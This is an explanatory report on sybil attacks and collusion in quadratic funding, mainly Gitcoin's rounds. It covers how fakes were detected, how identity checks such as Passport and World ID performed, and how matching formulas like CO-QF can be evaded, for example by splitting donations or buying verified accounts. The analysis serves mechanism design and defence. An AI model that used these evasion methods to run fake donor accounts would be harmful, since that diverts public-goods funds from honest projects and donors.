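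Gitcoin's *GR13 Governance Brief*, which covers round 13, describes a Chinese-language video that urged viewers to open fake accounts and donate from them to collect airdrops. The accompanying text claimed earnings of several hundred thousand yuan in tokens from the previous year. Reviewers suddenly began catching more fakes in the fifth batch of accounts they examined, and visits to the site from China rose at about the same time. Gitcoin suspected that the video was the cause but had not yet tested this.

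Gitcoin reported another large increase in airdrop farming in round 14, relative to attacks aimed at the matching pool. Its rules allowed a person to donate from one account in the hope of an airdrop, but not from several. According to Gitcoin, a farming account normally gives to at least five to ten projects that may issue tokens. This usually moves less matching money than sending every fake donation to one project, so Gitcoin overstated the effect of farming on the match when it said it was the same as that of a deliberate attack. Farmers can still take money from projects that will never have a token, such as a software library that nobody intends to profit from.

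### Paid promotion and gifts to donors

A project owner who doesn't want to open fake accounts can give other people a reason to open them. In round 14, Gitcoin found that someone had paid influencers to announce that a project would probably give tokens to its donors. Gitcoin didn't name the projects or the people who paid. After the previous round, the fraud team's leader had called the connection between owners and influencers "a big question". The round 14 finding doesn't show how often such payments were made or how much matching money they moved.

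Public promotion is hard to keep secret because it needs many recruits. A commenter on the round 13 brief argued that videos recruiting fake donors will always leak. A secret payment to an influencer is less likely to be discovered, because followers see only an opinion about which projects might issue tokens.

Other projects offered the reward directly. During round 14 Lenster, a social media application, gave out collectible digital badges, and community members reported a noticeable increase in its donations. Gitcoin had not yet analysed whether the badges caused the increase. Another project offered donors a special role in its online chat. In round 9, Minerva mentioned while asking for donations that it would soon have a token, but it did not offer donors anything.

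Buterin considers a donor's motive acceptable if they want the project to have the money, as QF assumes, but not if they want a benefit that goes only to donors, even if the benefit is small and the project is good. Matching is meant to correct for free riding. A personal reward needs no correction because each donor already receives all of it, but the formula still multiplies its effect.

Gitcoin would remove a project from matching if there was firm evidence that it had explicitly promised donors a reward. It had no clear policy on implied promises, which it left to discussion among its community representatives, and after round 15 the fraud team was still asking for a rule on chat roles and badges. These cases show that projects tried to attract donors with rewards, but not how many donations resulted.

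### Fileverse and the problem of proving who did it

The best-documented dispute concerns Fileverse, a small team building a file-sharing tool. Early in round 15, a Gitcoin reviewer removed its project, and a more senior colleague restored it within 24 hours. Gitcoin then published its suspicions in *Fileverse Grant Deactivation* and gave the team 72 hours to explain them. It eventually found that a targeted sybil attack had occurred, but could not connect the project's owners to it, and let the project stay.

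The suspicious accounts had donated only to Fileverse, whereas farmers usually spread their donations across several projects. One of the owners had donated at almost the same time as one of the fake accounts. More than 10% of the accounts that supported the project in that round had donated over ten times. Gitcoin also said that nearly 70% of Fileverse's earlier donations had come from sybil accounts, although the same list of evidence put donations from squelched users at just over 16%.

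Gitcoin theorized that the owners had found a "free shot". Early fake donations would attract real donors by moving the project up the site's listings and increasing the match displayed for each new dollar. Fileverse was already due more than $47,000 in matching funds on about $2,500 of donations. The real donations would still count after Gitcoin caught and squelched every fake account. If so, an owner could profit from an attack that seemed to have failed, and the fraud tax would not fully reflect it.

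Fileverse's founders answered each point. The two donations were 32 minutes apart, and the fake account had been donating almost daily for four weeks. The 10% figure came from the first hours of the round, when the project had 31 donors. They also argued that if a few obvious fakes could get a project removed, a rival could use them to destroy it.

The team then traced the money on the public blockchain, examining 198 addresses that had used the same transfer service as the fake accounts and had a similarly short history. Of these, 87 followed the same sequence of steps and then each donated to only one project, which in several cases was not Fileverse. This weakens the inference from the fake accounts' exclusive support for Fileverse, since other popular projects had attracted similar accounts. The tracing doesn't show who was paying. One person could have run the whole network for their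 own reasons, or several owners could have bought fake donations from the same supplier.

Gitcoin reasonably doubted that a malicious rival was using fake accounts to get Fileverse removed. Similar accounts had supported the project in rounds 13 and 14 without getting it removed, so a rival would have been repeating a tactic that had failed twice. But Gitcoin had no direct evidence against the project's owners either. The case shows only that fake accounts supported the project, which the round operator could deal with by squelching them. Punishing the team would have required much stronger evidence.

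### Attacks on other platforms

Records from other QF platforms are thinner. No comparable series of counts seems to be public for Giveth, which ran rounds in 2025, or for clr.fund, which encrypts donations so that donors can't prove to a briber where their money went.

In one round on HackerLink, a platform where DoraHacks promoted a round in early 2021, a single project received more than 70% of the votes and 95% of the matching pool, according to *Mitigate Quadratic Funding Inequality with a Progressive Tax System*. The organisers looked for sybil accounts and were surprised to find that most of the support was real. The project had mobilised its community, so identity checks would not have solved the problem. Once the project was far ahead, the round received very few new entries for almost two weeks.

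QF can produce such a result without any fraud. If 100 people give equal amounts, 70 to one project and ten to each of three others, the leader gets about 95% of the pool. There is no record of what the project told its supporters or whether it offered them anything, so it is unclear whether the recorded result involved collusion. A HackerLink round ran on a blockchain program that anyone could use directly, so attackers could bypass a login on the website. *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants* reports that the organisers added a stricter grace period to future rounds because projects competed so hard in the final days. They use it to verify projects' identities and search the voting records for sybils.

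The largest attack by number of fakes was on the tea protocol, which doesn't use QF. The protocol launched in a test version in early 2024 and plans to pay open-source developers in its own tokens according to how many other software packages rely on theirs. To exploit this, attackers published useless packages that listed one another as components. Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Susceptibility to Fraud of Monetary Incentive Mechanisms*, identified 71,710 of them on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code, or 2% of all packages there.

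This count is more reliable than any of Gitcoin's because the packages are public and many still contained the scripts that generated them. Swierzy and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found no mistakes, which makes it 95% likely that no more than 3% of the total were wrongly included. They also describe an impersonation attempt in which strangers proposed hundreds of changes to popular projects. Each change would have registered the stranger as the project's maintainer for tea's rewards.

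The tokens had no cash value at the time, so the attackers were working for a possible future payment, much as airdrop farmers do. They continued after researchers exposed them. The security firm Sonatype reported 15,000 such packages in April 2024, and by November 2025 Amazon Web Services had found more than 150,000 (*Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*, 2025).

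The damage also reached researchers who had nothing to do with tea. They often use the packages with the most dependents (other packages that rely on them) as a sample of important, trustworthy software. Swierzy and colleagues found that 532 of the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents were fakes. None of the fakes appeared in the top 1,000 when the count also included indirect dependents, which rely on a package through other packages.

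## How well do identity checks keep out fake accounts?

Gitcoin asks donors for evidence that they are real people before they donate. Afterwards, it searches the donation records for fake accounts and removes their effect on the match. Both methods make large errors, partly because real newcomers and cheaply made fakes both have new accounts with very little history.

### The trust bonus

For several years, the main check before donating was the trust bonus, which set the 50% to 150% weights mentioned earlier. A $100 donation from an unverified donor reached the project in full but drew only half the usual match. Donors could raise their weight by linking other accounts, such as Google or Twitter, or by registering with specialist identity services, according to Gitcoin's *Quadratic Funding is under Sybil attack*.

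This made unverified fake accounts less useful, but it tripled the effect of any that an attacker verified. In the earlier $100,000 example, 100 honest donors and a rival owner's 100 accounts each give $10. If the bonus multiplies each project's raw match, the owner's match falls from $50,000 to $25,000 when only the honest donors verify, but rises to $75,000 when only the fake accounts are verified.

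Attackers have more reason to verify than honest donors do, because the extra match goes to them. Gitcoin's check was also easy to pass. For round 15, Gitcoin told donors who wanted the full bonus that they might need to open accounts on platforms they didn't yet use.

### Passport stamps

From round 14, donors could collect these links in Gitcoin Passport, which records each one as a "stamp". The best test of the stamps comes from round 15, when 20,055 people used Passport. Gitcoin's *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* found that 87% of them reached a weight above 100%, but many of the linked accounts were nearly empty. Almost every Passport included a Twitter account, but fewer than half included one with more than ten posts, and fewer than one in ten included a GitHub account with five or more software repositories. Gitcoin suspected that attackers were meeting the minimum with accounts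 bought in bulk, though honest users may also have stopped once they had enough stamps.

Gitcoin did not find that it squelched fewer accounts among donors with a higher bonus, although it should have if stamps identified real people. Of the accounts it squelched, 58% had Passports, compared with about 50% of all donors, so it squelched roughly 27% of Passport users and 20% of everyone else. The detection software that labelled the accounts made many mistakes, and the figures omit any attackers whom Passport deterred. Still, they provide no evidence that having a Passport made an account less likely to be fake.

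Stamps from social media are cheap to fake. In the University of Cambridge price index, the average price is $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and $0.11 for LinkedIn, so an attacker could get all three for under 30 cents. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so six stamps verified with the same phone number are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

An attacker can save more by using one phone number for several accounts on the same platform. Suppose a number costs $5 and can verify five accounts, and each account costs another $1 to set up. An operator who assumes one number per account would expect 100 fakes to cost $600, but the attacker needs only 20 numbers and pays $200. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) found in *Identity Amortization* that this kind of sharing makes per-account estimates overstate an attacker's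 costs by 1.6 to 4.3 times. A strict enough limit on accounts per phone number removes the saving without raising the price for someone with one account.

### Scores based on wallet history

Passport later began to evaluate donors by their past transactions. Gitcoin made it a separate company in 2024, and the firm Holonym then bought it and renamed it Human Passport. In an account of Gitcoin's April 2025 round, Human Passport (2025) describes software that compares each donor's wallet with those of known humans and known sybils and scores it from 0 to 100, without the donor having to do anything.

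According to Human Passport's *Available models and recommended scores*, the model that combines several blockchains passes 96% of verified humans and 3% of known sybils at the recommended threshold of 50. At the same threshold, the model that uses only Ethereum passes 94% of the humans and 9% of the sybils. Raising the Ethereum model's threshold to 75 reduces the share of sybils that pass to 5%, but also reduces the share of humans that pass to 89%.

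In a round with 1,000 donors, 220 of them fake, the combined model would accept about 749 real people and seven fakes, and reject 31 real people. It is likely to do worse in real rounds. The humans in the test had already passed the stamp check, so the test leaves out honest people who would have failed it. The fake accounts came from a list of known fakes, and undetected ones may look more human. A wallet with too few transactions gets a score of −1, so the round operator has to decide how to treat newcomers.

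Bennett and colleagues note that rules based on how long a wallet has held its tokens deter hasty attackers, but that a patient attacker can get around them by funding wallets months ahead.

There is little evidence from actual rounds. Gitcoin's *Sybil Resistance in Quadratic Funding* (2024) credits Passport with cutting flagged addresses by about 60% in the April 2025 round, but the page is dated four months before that round.

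### Finding fakes after they donate

Under its old system, Gitcoin looked for fake accounts in three ways. Human reviewers judged a sample of accounts, fixed rules flagged known patterns, and a classifier trained on the reviewers' decisions scored the remaining accounts. Gitcoin's *A Community Based Roadmap for Sybil Detection Across Web 3* (2022) describes the classifier as a random forest, which combines the outputs of many simple decision trees. According to Bernardineli, the most useful clues in round 11 were shared internet addresses and the date a donor opened their GitHub account.

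Setting the classifier to flag more accounts catches more fakes but also more real people. Gitcoin said it preferred to let some fakes through. It kept human reviewers partly because EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions about people. Reviewers made mistakes too. One who could read Chinese saw that a GitHub profile was gibberish, which a colleague who couldn't might have missed.

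The table shows how the balance between the three methods changed. In round 12, more than one method flagged some of the accounts.

| Round | Donors reviewed by people | Flags from people | Flags from rules | Flags from classifier | Total flagged | Estimated sybils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17.2% | 1,571 | 2,811 | 3,986 | 8,100 | 4,753 |
| 13 | 36.8% | 951 | 1,067 | 53 | 2,071 | 2,453 |
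| 14 | 6.1% | 641 | 6,074 | 9,358 | 16,073 | 9,916 |

Even if Gitcoin caught all of the estimated 9,916 sybils in round 14, it also flagged 6,157 real donors. In that case, 38% of its flags were wrong (between 30% and 47%, given the sampling error in the estimate), and it squelched more than one in six real donors. If it caught only 80% of the sybils, just over half of its flags were wrong. These calculations assume that the reviewers' judgements were correct. If reviewers missed well-made fakes, fewer flags were wrong.

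Bernardineli reported that Gitcoin caught about 83% of sybils in round 11. But this figure is the share of donors flagged (5.3%) divided by the estimated share who were sybils (6.4%), so it assumes that every flagged donor was a sybil. The same calculation gives 162% for round 14, though a catch rate can't exceed 100%.

### The cut in human review

Gitcoin's fraud team blamed the excess flags in round 14 partly on a budget cut. In round 13, 37 people did 12,000 reviews for $17,050. In round 14, ten people did 3,000 for $3,000. The average number of reviews per account also fell, from about 1.9 (12,000 reviews of 6,405 accounts) to 1.1 (3,000 reviews of 2,729 accounts), so few accounts got a second review. With so few new human judgements to learn from, the classifier relied too much on the fixed rules. The team also blamed a rise in real attacks and in the number of accounts that the rules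 flagged.

The cut is probably only part of the explanation. In round 12, people reviewed almost three times as large a share of donors as in round 14, yet Gitcoin flagged 1.7 times as many accounts as the estimated number of sybils. However, Bernardineli's higher estimate for round 12, which includes squelched accounts, is 7,635 sybils, close to the number flagged.

The software automatically restored a squelched donor's influence if the account's activity came to look more human. Under the procedure described in Gitcoin's roadmap, it did not do this if a human reviewer had marked the account as fake. Gitcoin's figures for appeals cover projects, not donors. In round 14 it handled about 42 appeals, rejecting 22, approving ten and passing ten to the organisers of other rounds.

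### Real people who look fake

A 2023 dispute over Gitcoin's Beta Round shows who can be flagged as fake by mistake. Gitcoin ran more than 20 tests on the round's donations and dropped many of them because they flagged too many apparently honest people or had little connection with suspected fakes. It kept others, including one that flagged any wallet with fewer than five transactions.

The donor count for WarmOFF, a research project by a small university team in Romania, fell from 43 to 11. Its founder said he had personally brought in 25 to 30 people who were new to cryptocurrency. They had opened wallets, bought currency through the same two or three services and donated, so their records were short and nearly identical. A Gitcoin staff member checked by hand and became more suspicious, partly because some of the donors' wallets were directly linked. WarmOFF's instructions had also told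 donors how to raise their Passport score by creating empty GitHub projects. But the staff member conceded that the five-transaction rule had probably caught some innocent newcomers. Gitcoin had not announced the rule before the round, and he argued that an announcement would only have helped attackers avoid it.

Another project, Mycelia, had sent money to new wallets that then donated to it, as someone running fake accounts would. Mycelia said it was covering transaction fees for Indigenous people who couldn't afford them, and the transaction record is consistent with both explanations.

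Passport was a barrier for some people. A trainer who had worked with teenagers from the Garifuna community, an Afro-Indigenous people of Central America, said in the same discussion that it took five hours to set up their wallets and teach them basic transactions. Creating Passports took another five hours, and only eight of the teenagers obtained any stamps. A round for AI evaluations that screened donors by their wallets could have the same problem, because many of the nurses and teachers it was meant to include would have no transaction history.

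### Exclude the unverified or remove the fakes?

In its report on round 14, Gitcoin's fraud team described a game with 100 players, 20 of them fake. If the game requires verification, perhaps 20 players verify fully, another 20 verify partly, and the other 60 can't play. If everyone can play and the organisers then remove suspected fakes, they might remove 13 fakes and, by mistake, two real people, leaving 78 real people and seven fakes.

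The numbers in Gitcoin's example are hypothetical, and its detection in round 14 was less accurate. At that round's rates, about 22 of the 100 players would be fake and the organisers would remove 36. If they caught 80% of the fakes, about 60 real people and four fakes would remain. More real people would still have a say than under verification, but only because the example assumes so few people would verify their identity. Gitcoin also noted that some of the 40 verified players might be fake.

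One participant in the discussion objected that nobody knows how many fakes a detection system has missed, and that attacking such a system costs far less than defending it. He preferred a published requirement, such as a Passport worth $25, with loans for people who couldn't afford one. Another participant replied that this would favour people with the time and ability to meet it.

A price of $25 per account would not stop a serious attack and would deter many donors. The owner in the $100,000 example would do best by opening about 530 extra accounts and would still make about $71,000. In round 11, the typical donor's median gift was $1.43, and few people would spend $25 to have a gift of that size matched. In its analysis of round 15, Gitcoin found that Passport and detection software gave much stronger evidence together than separately, which favours using both.

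### Proof of personhood

Stamps show that someone controls certain accounts. Proof of personhood is meant to go further by giving each person only one credential. Its main forms differ in what they check.

| Form | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official documents | A company or government checks a passport or identity card | Checks at a cryptocurrency exchange | Excludes people without papers |
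| Biometrics | A device scans part of the body and looks for an earlier registration | World ID, which scans irises | People can't replace their irises if the data leaks |
| Social connections | Existing members vouch for new ones | BrightID | Members can vouch for their own fakes |
| Simultaneous tests | Everyone solves puzzles at the same moment | Idena | AI may learn to solve the puzzles |

Gitcoin accepted BrightID and Idena as ways to earn the trust bonus, but it also gave credit for ordinary social media accounts, so an attacker could choose the cheapest option.

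None of these methods is certain to limit each person to one account. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) cites World's own technical paper, in which World expects that determined attackers may fool or compromise its scanners. If a round accepts a credential from any one of three providers, a single person could also register with each and donate three times. A limit of three accounts per person is still much better than no limit.

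### AI-run identities and markets for verified accounts

AI makes it easier to keep a fake account convincing. Software can now write the posts, build the GitHub projects and make the small transactions that used to take a person's time. University of Cambridge researchers point to a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. In the phone number example, if AI cut the other costs from $1 to ten cents per account, 100 fakes would cost $110 instead of $200. Phone numbers would make up $100 of that, so limits on sharing them would matter more.

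*Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) argues that AI is making CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, less effective. It also argues that a single check at registration gives no lasting protection, because automation can then keep many accounts active with little effort. It proposes giving every account new tasks at regular intervals, so that running 100 accounts always takes 100 times the human effort of running one. The scheme needs quick tasks that people can do and AI can't, and these are getting harder to find.

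Operators can also copy AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf, at almost no cost. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) concludes that proof of personhood can't simply be extended to agents, because they have no body to tie an identity to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends linking every agent to a person who can hold only one basic credential. The organizers of a funding round could then count all of one person's agents as a single donor, but they would still need a reliable way to identify the person.

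Attackers can also buy accounts that have already passed a check. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a Chinese-language shop that sells TikTok accounts in bulk, including some advertised as having completed China's real-name verification. So the cost of a check to an honest user is a poor guide to what an attacker will pay. There seems to be no public measurement of how much AI or these markets have lowered the cost of attacking a funding round.

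### Who owns the identity check?

Using World ID in a funding round for AI evaluations would create a conflict of interest. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded and chairs Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, according to Сизов (2026), in *Компанія Сема Альтмана, що спеціалізується на скануванні очей проводить звільнення*. In such a round, Tools for Humanity would help decide who could direct money to tests of OpenAI's models.

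There is no evidence that OpenAI owns World ID or that anyone has used it to influence a vote. Its design would also make it hard to block donors for their views, since it confirms that someone has registered without linking each use to their iris scan. But the company behind World ID influences who can register by choosing where to offer scans, and governments also have influence. Kenya barred World over privacy and financial concerns, and South Korea fined it $830,000 for alleged privacy violations. A round that depended on one such company would also be exposed to its business troubles. TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) reports job cuts at the company in June 2026.

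A milder conflict of interest already arose in Gitcoin's April 2025 round, when Human Passport both screened donors and competed for matching funds. It openly called itself "both a defender and a grantee". Nothing suggests that it favoured its own supporters, but a body that scores donors shouldn't receive money that depends on the scores.

### Real people under someone else's control

Idena offers the best evidence of what happens when a check works. Every one to three weeks, all its users had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes, so hardly anyone could maintain more than one account. Users who passed earned tokens. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that bots failed to create fake accounts between August 2019 and May 2022. AI has improved greatly since then, so these puzzles might not stop bots today.

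Even so, a few operators took control of much of the network by paying real people to take the tests and hand over the keys to their accounts. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of accounts and almost half of the rewards. The rewards were as little as $2 to $14 per account for about half an hour's work every few weeks. Two of the three authors hold Idena's tokens, and one of the two is a founder, so they had little reason to exaggerate Idena's failure.

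Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that telling independent people apart from those who act on someone else's instructions is the same problem as detecting collusion. The owner in the $100,000 example paid 100 recruits $100 each, or $10,000 in total. At $14 each, they would cost $1,400, and all of them could pass an iris scan.

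## Can the matching formula discount people who act together?

Identity checks can't exclude real people who donate on someone else's orders, but the round operator can change the formula so that donors who behave alike add less to the match than donors who behave differently. This works on both fake accounts and organised real people, and the operator doesn't have to prove that donors made a deal. But it also reduces the influence of honest people who happen to agree.

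In *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) consider that side effect unavoidable because natural agreement and planned collusion look the same mathematically. They propose that the formula give more matching money for support from varied groups of people and stop trying to separate good coordination from bad.

### A limit on each pair of donors

Buterin proposed the earliest of these rules, pairwise-bounded QF, in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*. Under plain QF, donors i and j together add 2√(cᵢcⱼ) to a project's raw match. Buterin multiplies that amount by

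k = M/(M + T)

Here M is an amount of money that the operator chooses, and T measures how much the two donors overlap. For each project, the operator multiplies the two donors' gifts together and takes the square root, then adds up the results over the whole round to get T. The more money two people put into the same projects, the lower their k. Together they can't draw more than 2M, however much they give.

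This almost eliminates the attack by two rich partners. Suppose M is $10 and the honest project has 100 donors who give $10 each. Each pair of donors has a k of one half and adds $10, so the raw match is $49,500. Two partners who each put $50,000 into their own project add just under $20 to its raw match. From a $100,000 pool they would get about $40, compared with $50,251 under plain QF.

The rule does not reduce the share taken by an owner with 100 fake accounts that give $10 each. Those accounts form the same pairs as the honest donors, so the owner still takes half the pool. With 1,000 accounts giving $1 each, the owner takes about $94,800, compared with $90,984 under plain QF, because the formula discounts small gifts less than larger ones. Buterin's bound on what n colluding accounts can draw, n(n − 1)M, is $20 for two accounts but $99,000 for a hundred.

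Gitcoin first used the rule in its third round, in 2019, when 477 people gave $163,279 to 80 projects. Buterin's *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019) compares the results with what plain QF would have paid. A project that looked for bugs in Ethereum software, and got most of its donations from two gifts of $4,500, received $415 in matching funds instead of about $2,000. An educational project whose largest gift was $100 received $1,274 instead of $750. Buterin had also hoped that the rule would favour projects that appealed to different camps, since donors from different camps give to fewer of the same projects. He found no such effect, because the donors did not yet divide into camps.

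*Gitcoin Grant CLR match math spec* (Bernardineli, 2021) shows that by round 8, Gitcoin's formula had a constant of 1 where Buterin's has M. Any two donors who each gave well over a dollar to one project therefore added nearly the same amount to its match, whether they gave $10 or $1,000. This stopped rich donors from dominating but made the number of accounts matter even more. The formula also weighted each pair by the higher of the two donors' trust bonuses, so an unverified fake account got the full benefit of verification when it was paired with a project's verified honest donors.

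### The objection about like-minded donors

In the discussion of Buterin's proposal, one participant asked about people who support every climate project because they care about climate change. Their donations would overlap heavily, so they would lose much of their match without having colluded. Buterin replied that the operator recalculates the overlap in each round, so the discount does not build up. Donors also lose nothing by spreading their money, since two people who each give $1 to the same ten projects draw the same total match as two who each give $10 to one project. He conceded that the rule discriminates against strong preferences more than plain QF does, but thought this acceptable because close-knit groups have other ways to organise and so need the subsidy less.

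Another participant pointed out that two conspirators could avoid the discount by never donating to the same project. Each could run a publicity campaign persuading strangers to back a worthless project, and the strangers' donations would overlap little. Buterin agreed and doubted that any funding rule could solve this, since a formula can't distinguish a project that benefits many people from one that has fooled many people.

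### Rules that reward looking different

Under pairwise-bounded QF, two people who back the same project raise their overlap and can't lower it by backing other projects. Later designs gave up this property. *A Proposal to Improve Pairwise Coordination Subsidies* would set k by the correlation between two donors' gifts, so that two people who divide their money in identical proportions draw no matching funds. Those two people could lower their correlation by each backing different projects as well.

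Buterin found a way around the discount. Suppose two accounts each give $10 to one project and nothing else. Their correlation is 1, so they add no matching funds. If each then gives $990 to a separate project that it owns, the correlation falls to 0.01 and they recover 99% of the match. They also get the $990 back. The proposer replied that the operator could ignore projects with a single donor and use data from past rounds. Those measures would block the simplest version, but an attacker could still spread money across projects that other people support.

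Gitcoin's early cluster matching, introduced in round 18, had the same weakness. *wtf is cluster matching qf* explains that the method puts donors who backed exactly the same set of projects into one group, adds up their gifts and only then takes the square root. If 100 accounts each give $10 to one project and nothing to any other, they count as a single donor giving $1,000 and draw no match.

Miller and colleagues report that Gitcoin abandoned this way of grouping donors because colluders could easily get themselves placed in different groups. To do this, each account gives a significant sum to the target project and a small sum to its own unique selection of others. Even a round with eight projects offers 128 selections that include the target, enough to put each of 100 accounts in its own group. The formula would then give the colluders the full $99,000.

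Another abandoned design had the opposite problem. It guaranteed that if every member of a group gave more, the match would grow only with the square root of the increase, whereas under plain QF it grows in proportion. It did this by taking an extra square root of a donor's gift whenever the donor had a connection to the group on the other side of a comparison. But Gitcoin's groups overlapped so much that this often happened to every gift. Within one comparison, a donor might then have to give 16 times as much to double the gift's effect. The results were so even that staff, round managers and project owners doubted whether the formula was picking out good projects at all. Miller and colleagues know of these doubts only from casual conversations, since they didn't interview anyone about that version.

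### How CO-QF works

Connection-oriented quadratic funding (CO-QF) replaced both designs. Gitcoin calls it COCM or, again, cluster matching. CO-QF compares pairs of groups instead of pairs of people, as plain QF does. The groups could be a company's departments, a city's neighbourhoods or, for a round on AI evaluations, donors' employers. Gitcoin first looked for outside data on its donors, such as public records of events they had attended, but only about 20% had any, so it used the projects themselves as the groups. Everyone who gives to a project belongs to its group, with a weight equal to the share of their donations that went to that project.

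To calculate the raw match for a project X, the operator considers every ordered pair of groups, g and h, and does the following:

1. Take the people who are in g but not in h. Multiply what each gave to X by their weight in g, and add up the results.
2. Take the people who are in h but not in g. Multiply what each gave to X by their weight in h, and add up the results.
3. Multiply the two sums, take the square root and add it to X's raw match.

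If either sum is zero, that pair of groups adds nothing. X therefore gets a match only when people on both sides of some division support it. If each person is a separate group, the procedure gives the same result as plain QF.

If each project's donors form a group, project X's own group adds nothing to X's match. Everyone who gave to X is in that group, so when the operator compares it with any other group, nobody on the other side has given to X. X's entire match therefore comes from comparisons between other projects' groups. Someone who gives only to X is in none of those groups, so their donation adds nothing to the match.

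### The same 100 accounts under CO-QF

The table applies this to an owner whose 100 accounts each give $10 to the owner's project, in a round with 100 other projects. Plain QF gives a raw match of $99,000 in every row.

| What each account also gives | Total given to other projects | Raw match under CO-QF |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| $1 to the same other project | $100 | $0 |
| $1 to every other project | $10,000 | $0 |
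| $1 to a different other project | $100 | $9,000 |
| $10 to a different other project | $1,000 | $49,500 |

In the fourth row, each account has given $11, so its weight in the other project's group is 1/11. Its $10 to the owner's project therefore counts as 10/11 of a dollar. The gift it is compared with counts as the same amount, so the square root of their product is also 10/11. Summing over the 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs of groups gives 9,900 × 10/11 = 9,000.

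This cuts the attack by more than 90%. It also slows the attack's growth, because once every other project has an account attached to it, additional accounts have to share the same groups. With 200 accounts, the raw match in the fourth row doubles to $18,000, while under plain QF it would quadruple to about $398,000. The match also depends on the number of other projects. With only ten, 100 accounts giving $1 each would earn about $818.

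However, the owner's payout also depends on the other projects' raw matches. If each honest donor in the round backs only one project, every honest project has a raw match of zero. Unless the round has a cap, the owner in the fourth row then takes the entire $100,000 pool after spending $100 on other people's projects. Under plain QF, an honest project with 100 donors would have kept about half the pool.

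That is an extreme case, and in real rounds some honest donors do support several projects. But it shows that newcomers who come to support a friend's project are most at risk, because unlike an attacker who has read the algorithm, they usually don't know to spread their gifts across projects.

One of the volunteer managers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed complained that CO-QF penalises people who independently reach the same conclusions about which projects deliver and donate accordingly, and said that this had already happened. Under the published algorithm, if 100 people all support the same five projects and nobody else does, the projects get no match, because each person is in all five groups and no comparison separates them.

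Both problems would probably be worse in a round for AI evaluations. Speakers of a small language might support one test in that language and nothing else. Specialists who agree on the five best tests would look like a collusion ring. These are inferences from the algorithm, since nobody seems to have used CO-QF to fund AI evaluations.

### Why no formula can stop splitting entirely

Joel Miller, the lead designer of CO-QF, and Umar Khan, Gitcoin's head of data, argue briefly in *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20* that every rule of this kind must be open to fake accounts if it uses only donation data.

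If a matching rule never lets anyone gain by splitting their donations between two accounts, it can't pay a match to anyone. The formula treats two real donors, Alice and Bob, the same as two accounts belonging to one person, Charlie, who gave the sum of their donations. Since Charlie can't gain by splitting, Alice and Bob together can't draw more match than Charlie would from a single account. Merging donors this way, two at a time, eventually leaves a single donor, who gets no match, so the original group can't get one either.

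A formula can therefore make an attack more expensive but can't make it pointless. To do better, the operator needs information from outside the donation records, such as identity checks or reliable data on who belongs to which group.

### Simulated attacks

Miller and Khan also tested how much projects gain from fake accounts, using the records of a round with just over 4,000 donors. For each project, they split the ten largest donors into up to 100 accounts each without adding any money. Under CO-QF, even 1,000 new accounts gained a project at most 0.2 percentage points of the funding, far less than under plain QF.

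The accounts in this test were fragments of the same donors, so they presumably resembled one another closely, which is the pattern CO-QF discounts most. Miller and Khan say they tried many attack strategies but not all, and that others may work better. *COCM* (2024), a set of Gitcoin slides, tells round operators that the method is "not ironclad" and that exploits exist.

Gitcoin's working version also differs from the published algorithm. Gitcoin's *[PASSED] GG20 Program Round Matching Results* describes an upgrade, before round 20 in 2024, that estimates how closely a donor is connected to a project through chains of other donors and projects. In Gitcoin's experiments, the upgraded version resisted fake accounts better "by a large margin", but the company gave no figures. The $9,000 in the table might be lower with the upgrade.

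Miller tested one kind of scattering after a project owner noticed 46 donations in Round 20 from wallets that seemed to have sent the same small sum to about 100 projects at a time. The owner suspected that these donations had lowered his match. Miller recalculated the results without them, and Gitcoin found that the project's share of the pool rose by only 0.00000027. Adding as many as 5,000 more such donors also changed almost nothing, because accounts that give to all the same projects are in all the same groups, as in the table's third row. The test doesn't cover accounts that each choose different projects, which is the kind of scattering that works.

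Airdrop farmers spread small gifts over several projects. CO-QF discounts them heavily if they all pick the same projects, but if their selections vary, they look like the well-connected donors it favours.

### Evidence from people who used it

Miller and colleagues report that Gitcoin hosted 38 rounds from late 2023, when it introduced CO-QF, to when the paper was written. Round operators could choose plain QF, CO-QF or a blend, and 32 rounds used CO-QF or a blend. Those 32 rounds paid out about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. The paper gives an adoption rate of 89%, which matches the share of money, while the share of rounds is 84%.

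These figures show that operators liked the method, which is weaker evidence than a finding that it sent money to better projects. Gitcoin was also recommending it to them at the time.

All eight volunteer managers interviewed thought CO-QF distributed money better than plain QF, and five said it gave a clearer picture of what would benefit their community. Miller and colleagues chose them partly because none worked for Gitcoin, and asked open questions to avoid leading them. But nobody had a correct answer to compare the results with. Half of the managers also worried that CO-QF gave people less reason to take part, because more donors no longer guaranteed a project more matching money.

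The paper's simulations involved 25 people in five groups of five, who cared about one another to varying degrees and donated to a single project with an unlimited matching pool. Over 50 trials at each setting, CO-QF came at least as close as plain QF to the best level of funding. The simulations included no fake accounts, no competing projects and nobody who chose their group to raise the match. The results support the claim that CO-QF corrects for friends being generous to one another, but provide little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker.

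The paper discloses that one of its three researchers worked part-time for Gitcoin while designing this version of CO-QF and doing some of the research. Another, Weyl, co-invented QF. No one unconnected to the method seems to have published a comparable evaluation. In *New ACM article*, a forum post announcing the paper, Miller wrote that he didn't think the method was perfect and asked for criticism.

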